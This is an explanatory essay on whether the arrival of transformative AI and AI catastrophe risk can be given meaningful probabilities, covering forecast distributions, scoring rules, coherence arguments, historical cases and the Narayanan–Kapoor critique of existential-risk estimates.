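# Can the arrival of transformative AI be given probabilities and dates, and should a risk have to be measured before it is taken seriously?

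## What an AI timeline forecast says and how it can be checked

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The two that attract most attention are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasting groups, surveyed researchers and company heads now put dates and probabilities on such milestones. Critics reply that nobody can attach a meaningful probability to an event that has no precedent, no agreed definition and no track record of earlier forecasts. People also disagree about whether an institution should insist on a reliable number before it acts, if nobody can supply one. Insisting may protect policy from speculation, or it may mean neglecting a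 grave problem because it is hard to measure.

In November 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates earlier within the week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that influential forecasts far exceed what OpenAI and Google have recorded about AI at work inside their own companies.

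### Dates as probability distributions

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in an autumn 2026 interview that AGI could come in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). A date given without a probability is ambiguous. It might be the year he thinks most likely, the year by which he thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, the earliest year he finds plausible, or the year by which he is nearly certain it will have arrived. These years can be decades apart for the same set of beliefs.

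A complete timeline removes the ambiguity by giving a probability for every date. If T is the year in which AI reaches the milestone, F(t) is the probability that T is no later than year t. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% quantiles are the years in which it reaches those values. F may stay below 100%, because a forecaster may give some probability to "never". If that probability is 30%, F levels off at 70%, so the forecast has a median but no 90% quantile. If it is 60%, F levels off at 40% and the forecast has no median either.

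*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August for the AI Futures Project, gives quantiles of this sort for the arrival of the automated coder. This is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo put the 10%, 50% and 90% points at January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Eli Lifland put them at June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Their medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% points are about forty years apart. A reader who saw only the medians would think the two forecasts were similar, and would miss that Lifland leaves a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives after October 2070 or never.

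Lifland's distribution has a short early side and a long late tail, as timelines typically do, and in such a distribution the most likely year usually falls before the median. This made the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, easy to misread. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who took 2027 for the median thought the forecast was earlier than it was.

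### Conditional and unconditional medians

Many published medians depend on a condition, and dropping it changes the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions within about a year. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

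News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050". But take one forecaster who holds both figures. Her probability of agreement by 2050 is

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

She thinks it probably won't arrive by 2050. Her unconditional median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057 or 2058. This calculation is correct for one person with these beliefs but only a rough guide to the panel, because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and the median of products is generally not the product of the medians.

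The question also uses a vote of the panel as a proxy for AGI itself. Panelists could be slow to agree that a system meets the definition, or could keep disagreeing, even if it does. An earlier LEAP question was about what share of panelists would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the end of 2030. A forecast that a fifth of them will choose a scenario does not mean that the scenario has a one-in-five chance of coming true. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error caused by this framing, and the institute revised both its report and the post.

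The AI Futures Project attaches a different condition to its forecasts. Its August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), issued on November 10, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a reader accepts a 60% chance of some milestone in 2027 on that assumption, but also sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule 2027 out. The reader's own probability for 2027 is then 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, which makes the milestone unlikely that year even though the reader accepts the forecast's view of the technology.

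### Current forecasts

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the end of the century, and much of the spread comes from differences in the milestone being forecast. The AI Futures Project's November update forecasts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. AI Impacts, which has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026 from answers gathered in December 2024. The figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026), a RAND report, gives an approximate time remaining instead of a date for Metaculus, a website where the public posts and updates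 probabilities.

| Forecaster and source | Time of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
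| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus (Sarma and colleagues) | As of early 2026 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI under the site's own criteria | About five years from 2025 |
| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

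The last two rows show why it is hard to get a single number from experts. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to fill every occupation, yet the two questions produced dates 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts also fixes the probability in some questions ("in what year will the chance reach 50%?") and the year in others ("what is the chance by this year?"), and a respondent's answers to the two kinds may not fit a single probability curve.

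The dates a survey produces also depend on how the answers are analysed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* compared three treatments of the same survey data. Fitting a standard curve to each answer about tasks and averaging the probabilities gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The same method applied to occupations gave 2051, 2110 and 2843. Pooling both questions, with a more flexible curve and the median instead of the average, gave 2048, 2073 and 2103. All three are defensible summaries of the researchers' answers, which is a reason to treat any one of them as uncertain.

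Forecasts also go out of date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the start of 2026 and April. By August, his median was November 2027. The AI Impacts answers predate all of these forecasts. They also come from only about 10% of the researchers invited, and AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

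### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters who give probabilities can be judged right or wrong only over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, if she gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. If only 50 happen, she was overconfident, and if 90 happen, she was underconfident.

Calibration is not enough by itself. Take ten questions, five of which turn out "yes". Anna assigns 50% to all ten. Ben assigns 80% to five of them, of which four come true, and 20% to the other five, of which one comes true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben plainly knows more. A scoring rule, a formula that grades probabilities against outcomes, captures the difference. With p for the stated probability, o for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and N for the number of questions, the two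 usual rules are:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ [o × ln p + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)]

Both scores are penalties in this form, so lower is better. Anna's Brier score is 0.25. Ben's is 0.16, the average of 0.04 for each of the eight questions where he leaned the right way and 0.64 for each of the other two.

Under both rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Suppose Ben believes that an event has probability q but reports p. His expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when p = q. The same holds for the logarithmic rule, but the two rules' penalties for confident mistakes differ greatly. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier penalties are 0.98 and almost 1.00. Their logarithmic penalties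 are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who had said 0% would face an infinite one. Disagreements about rare and grave events are often between 1% and 0.1%, so the choice of rule matters a good deal for them.

Forecasts on ordinary questions can be scored. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard. More recent AI forecasters match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The arrival of AGI, however, is a single event that may be decades away. If someone gives it a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and it happens in 2029, she may have judged badly, or her estimate may have been sound and the less likely outcome occurred. The event cannot be repeated to find out which.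 Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's chief weaknesses.

The usual remedy is to score forecasts of nearer steps. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system would complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The question was unambiguous, and a series of such questions builds a track record. However, skill at forecasting a benchmark months ahead may not carry over to forecasting social upheaval decades ahead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most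 forecasters expected too little progress over the past 18 months.

A forecast also can't be scored unless people can tell when its milestone has been reached. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report, which is unusual in grading its own predictions each year, does not define AGI for this one. Researchers already differ on whether AGI has arrived. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said that it exists now, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Vague forecasts can sometimes be made checkable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's loose prediction of "powerful AI" in terms that events could prove true or false.

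### Reference classes and Knight's distinction

Forecasters often start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they estimate the probability of a new one. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses one to estimate the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most. Early AI has spread faster than the PC did, so the blog gives a 50% chance that the delay will be under 10 years. Readers can check this reasoning, but the estimate depends on the choice of the PC. Electricity, or self-driving taxis held up by regulators, would suggest other figures, and there is no rule for deciding which class is right.

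In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk covers cases where people can work out a probability, either from the structure of the case, as with dice, or from statistics on many similar cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottle will burst, but knows what fraction will, and books the loss as a regular cost. Uncertainty covers situations too unusual to group with others, where people have only their judgment. Critics of AI timelines say the arrival of AGI is uncertain in this sense. Forecasters can grant that there are no frequencies to use and still reply that a judgment can be stated as a probability, and that a person who states one can bet on it and be scored. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the resulting number is informative. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports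 that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematicians put it at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known for any estimate.

### Capability, catastrophe and policy

That Swedish poll was about the chance of a catastrophe, which differs from both the date of a capability and the chance that a policy would help, though people often confuse the three in public argument. In the AI Impacts survey, the date for machines that do every task was 2042, while respondents to a separate question put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10% and an average of 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Neither figure follows from the other, since a person may expect AGI within three years and think it quite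 safe, or expect it in 2080 and think it probably fatal.

The word "timelines" can leave unclear which event a date refers to. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, lists several events that people mean by it, including a system with certain abilities, a visible effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately estimates how long after that people would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, giving 25% for less than 3 years, 50% for less than 10, and 75% for less than 50.

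Governments usually most need to know what effect a policy would have, and timeline forecasts provide less information about this than about anything else. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, which ask how the probability would change if the government took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten points out that the answers can mislead, because an estimate of the chance of disaster if a law passes partly reflects the conditions under which such a law would pass, as well as the law's effect.

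Comparing conditional forecasts can badly mislead people about a policy's effect, as an invented case shows. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or calm. In the alarming world, a safety law passes with probability 80%, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the law and 10% with it. In the calm world, the law passes with probability 10%, and the chance of catastrophe is 2% without it and 1% with it. The law halves the danger in both worlds. Yet the overall chance of catastrophe is 9% if the law passes and about 5% if it does not, because the law is much more likely to pass in the alarming world. Even if both conditional forecasts were perfectly calibrated, a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that the law does harm.

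## The case for putting probabilities on AI arrival dates

When a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, the 30% describes how strongly she believes that it will. Defenders of AI timelines say this is a perfectly good use of probability, even though she has no record comparable to the one of burst bottles that Frank Knight's champagne maker relies on.

### Probability as degree of belief

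The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a few years later, independently developed this subjective account, measuring a person's belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $30, their probability is 30%. The method needs no repeated trials, so it works for one-off events as well as for coin tosses. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that many people doubt whether unique events can have probabilities. They reply that people can report their beliefs about such events, such as whether Greece will leave the eurozone, and that policy decisions rest on such beliefs.

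Probabilities for different dates still have to be consistent with each other. Suppose Clara, answering two separate questions, gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and buys a ticket from her for $30 that pays $100 if it arrives by the end of 2040. Clara considers both prices fair, but she loses money whatever happens. The two trades leave her $10 down. If AGI arrives by the end of 2035, she collects $100 and owes $100, so her loss is still $10. It is also $10 if AGI arrives after 2040 or never, because neither ticket pays. If AGI arrives between 2036 and 2040, she owes $100 and collects nothing, for a total loss of $110.

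De Finetti proved that an opponent can construct such a trap for anyone whose prices break the rules of probability. Beliefs that obey the rules are called coherent, and anyone who sets prices by them is safe from the trap. The gap of more than half a century between AI Impacts' dates for automating every task and for automating every occupation suggests that researchers' beliefs about AI may contain subtler versions of Clara's mistake.

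The argument assumes that Clara will take either side of a bet at a single price. If she would buy the 2035 ticket only below $20, sell it only above $50 and otherwise decline, the bookmaker has far fewer ways to guarantee a profit from her. People who prefer ranges of probabilities to single ones start from this gap between buying and selling prices.

Coherence also does not make a forecast accurate. Someone who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive next Tuesday is coherent as long as she gives it a 1% chance of not arriving then. Kokotajlo and Lifland can both be coherent while putting their 90% points for the automated coder forty years apart. The betting argument shows that a person can have a probability for AGI by 2035 and that her probabilities must agree with one another, but it does not give anyone else a reason to trust them.

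### Plans that assume a date

Anyone who plans for AI is already treating some dates as likelier than others. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that nobody can logically support a high-stakes foreign policy decision without believing that it is likely enough to succeed to justify its cost. Suppose a ministry could spend $50 million on a programme that would prevent $1 billion of damage if AGI arrived within ten years, and would be useless otherwise. If the ministry goes by expected costs and benefits, the programme is worth funding when the chance of AGI within ten years is above 5%. A minister who rejects it because "nobody can know" is acting as though the chance were below 5%, and saying so would let her colleagues challenge that estimate.

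However, her decision shows only whether she thinks the chance is above or below 5%. A minister who funds the programme might think the chance is 6% or 90%. So the need to act forces people to judge roughly how likely something is, which is much less than giving a probability for every year.

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that they make such estimates themselves, in words. They call a risk "negligible", hold that restricting AI development would make things more dangerous, and favour policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asked how much more dangerous things would be, and what the range was. She was writing about catastrophe, but the same questions apply to someone who calls AGI "decades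 away".

### Fermi's "remote possibility"

People also read the same words differently. In January 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. If the splitting released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and with it a bomb. Szilard wanted to keep this from Germany, and asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to speak to Enrico Fermi. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying.

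Rabi's question changed what Fermi and Szilard were arguing about. By giving a bomb a 10% chance, Fermi agreed that it might well be possible, even though his "Nuts" had sounded like a rejection of the physics. They still disagreed about how to act on 10%. Szilard wrote that both men wanted to be conservative, which for Fermi meant playing the possibility down and for Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on March 3 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi also found them in a separate experiment.

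People now tell this story in the argument about AI, for example in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. The story is good evidence that "remote possibility" was a poor way to tell colleagues about a 10% chance of an atomic bomb. It is much weaker evidence that a great expert failed to foresee an invention. Some writers treat it that way, which is unfair to Fermi, since one in ten of the things that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will happen.

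Words can also make a chance sound better than it is. Friedman and colleagues describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, then told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

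### Grading and revising

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, notes in a discussion of old long-range forecasts that vague forecasts are hard to grade. Even a precise figure can be hard to grade if it comes without a probability. One of the forecasts it discusses, from 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. Whether this counts as a success depends on how far off the forecasters thought they might be, which the forecast doesn't include.

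Numbers also make it easier to see when opinion has moved, and by how much. Hickman's example is a Metaculus question, opened on December 11, 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% after a jump on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, newspaper readers saw a headline saying that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, a statement from President Biden that an invasion was a "distinct possibility", and another headline saying flatly that it would not happen, all of which are harder to compare than percentages. Hickman's example was chosen as a success, so it is little evidence of how well Metaculus does in general.

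Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a weakness of existential risk forecasts that repeating a forecasting tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman replies that forecasts should change as evidence comes in. Hickman is right, but coherence requires a forecaster's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold next year. If she gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and fully expects to give it 40% by next autumn, she should give it 40% now. Surprises may move her estimate in the same direction several times in a row, but the average change she expects next should still be zero.

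One of Hickman's own illustrations contains a slip that only numbers could have exposed. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at around one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But then the attack route alone contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk this person started with. After the attack, one in 10,000 is the most that her original figures allow. Had Hickman written that the person was "hardly worried" and would become "somewhat worried", nobody could have noticed a problem.

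When a critic objected that the model behind *AI 2027* relied on intuitive guesses, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that forecasting AGI is important and that nobody can account for all the relevant factors without guessing at some of them. A published model, even one with guesses in it, shows readers the reasoning that a vaguely justified date leaves out. The critic reran their code and concluded that two assumptions about accelerating progress largely determined the result. The fact that the critic could check this supports their argument for publishing. The finding also supports the critic's complaint that they should have stated those assumptions prominently, since few readers who see the date will run the code.

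### What rounding costs

All of this would matter little if numerical probabilities carried no more information than verbal ones. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The questions included who would win Russia's presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category, of the kind a verbal phrase might cover, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Rounding would have done no harm if the extra detail had been noise, and it might have helped if forecasters had been overconfident.

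It made the forecasts worse. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as with "we judge that" | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
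| Seven unequal categories, from the US intelligence guidelines of 2015 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their penalties were so small to begin with. If a forecaster gives 98% to an event that happens, her Brier penalty is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 75% raises the penalty to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much, although 75% is not a terrible forecast. Still, rounding clearly hurt the best forecasters most. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that coarse scales throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful people.

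For most forecasters, then, seven well-chosen phrases would work almost as well as percentages, if everyone agreed on what the phrases meant. On a deliberately cautious test, even superforecasters could reliably distinguish only about 11 grades of probability on average, each about nine percentage points wide. The study is good evidence that the difference between 30% and 40% can be meaningful, but it gives little reason to care about the difference between 31% and 32%.

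The researchers also scored forecasts of 14% or less with the harsher logarithmic rule. Under that rule, rounding improved the median score of forecasters as a whole by 7.5%, because many had been too sure that things wouldn't happen, but it made the superforecasters' median score 55% worse. A stated 2% chance of AGI next year may therefore be informative if the forecaster has a proven record, but may otherwise be misleading.

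Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost when numerical forecasts were rounded, but they did not ask anyone to forecast in words from the start. A bigger problem for AI timelines is that the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. The results held for both the shorter and the longer horizons in the data, but every question had to resolve during the tournament, so the results cannot show whether anyone can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance ten years ahead.

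### Forecasts over 25 years

Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce, because somebody has to collect them and then wait to see what happens. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had gathered from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He had asked both groups for the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. Over 25 years, the change happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear cases and 9 of the 40 border cases.

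Specialists did well on the nuclear questions. Their average Brier score over all three periods was 0.034, against 0.057 for educated non-specialists (lower is better). They also beat a rule that always forecast the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists raised proportionally fewer false alarms, as events they gave more than a 50% chance failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Their accuracy fell over longer periods, with their score rising from 0.02 at 5 years to 0.05 at 25. On borders, expertise made no significant difference (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for non-specialists), although both groups beat the frequency rule.

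The study also found a modest link between coherence and accuracy. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% annual risk comes to 63.4% over a century, but people often raise their estimates too little as the period lengthens. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to the formula and were also more accurate. With so few people, this could easily be a coincidence.

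These results show that long-range political forecasting is not always hopeless, but they are a weak basis for trusting AI timelines. The samples were tiny, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They used a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects so that the forecasters would have some chance of success, and concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. The subjects also had precedents that AGI lacks, since several countries had already built nuclear weapons and borders had often moved.

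The closest thing to AGI in the study was a question about nuclear war, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would do so within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. The ranking depends on a single outcome, which isn't enough to show whether 11% or 18% was the better estimate. Over a hundred years, the two groups' averages were 40% and 42%, so it would have made almost no difference which group someone trusted.

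## The case that the probabilities are too poorly grounded for public policy

Tetlock's specialists could draw on a history of nuclear tests and redrawn borders. There is no such history of AI destroying humanity, and some critics think this makes any probability for it worthless as a basis for law. Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, argued this in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay Hickman was answering. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously, and they think people debating AI have forgotten to do the same.

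In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgment.

### Past cases and theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has argued that a Greek exit from the eurozone, though it would have been a first, could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People have suggested comparing human extinction caused by AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent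 AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about. They admit that AI differs from insurance and politics only in degree, since no set of past cases is ever plainly the right one. They therefore also rely on judgment about how unusual an event must be before past cases stop helping.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, yet scientists can estimate how often one happens. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the relationship to larger ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world. They can then estimate the risk as the frequency of impacts above that energy.

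This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event, while the future of AI depends on inventions and governments. The closest equivalent Narayanan and Kapoor discuss is a group of models that estimate how much computing power AGI would need. These estimates depend on two assumptions, that AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain and that the brain performs a particular number of them. Both are much less certain than the assumptions behind asteroid estimates, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of such a system.

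Plentiful data do not always make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal estimates the risk from terrorism using a catalogue of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extrapolating this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years, but titotal advises against taking the figure very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent of the power law also changed considerably over the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, an exponent larger by 0.5 would make the estimate about 3,000 times smaller (10^3.5 ≈ 3,162).

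Even the asteroid estimate covers only the collision. As titotal points out, nobody has data on whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that an asteroid estimate can give the risk if nobody does anything, but an AI estimate has to include human action, because people have to build the AI and companies try to keep their products under control as a normal part of making them. A 3% risk of extinction could therefore mean the risk with today's safety work, or with whatever safety work and laws the forecaster expects in the future.

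Forecasters also have to allow for the chance that their model is wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has noted that when the risk is small, that chance often matters more than the model's estimate. No model can supply it, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the final figure is bound to be a guess. The same is true of asteroid risk, but there the guess only adjusts a well-supported estimate.

### Judgment and the XPT

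Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept judgment as an independent source of knowledge. They think a good intuition has to come from past cases or from some understanding of how things work, even if the forecaster cannot explain it, and that a forecaster who has neither is making up a number.

They take their evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Three-quarters of them gave 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. An expert at the upper quartile therefore gave an estimate at least 100 times as high as a superforecaster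 at the lower quartile.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, despite spending months trying to persuade one another with money on offer for success. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that the numbers partly reflect a general outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the participants' written reasons contained speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Track records have not settled who is right either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

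The form of the question can change the answer far more than months of argument did. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), to people from the same sample and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are already in mind. People think of figures between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and of lotteries when asked for odds. Anchoring may have affected both answers, so the difference does not show which is closer to the truth.

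In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one of its employees guessed that the wording would matter less to the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the institute had not tested it. Even an effect a thousand times smaller could change the experts' answers by a factor of 600.

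### Errors in both directions

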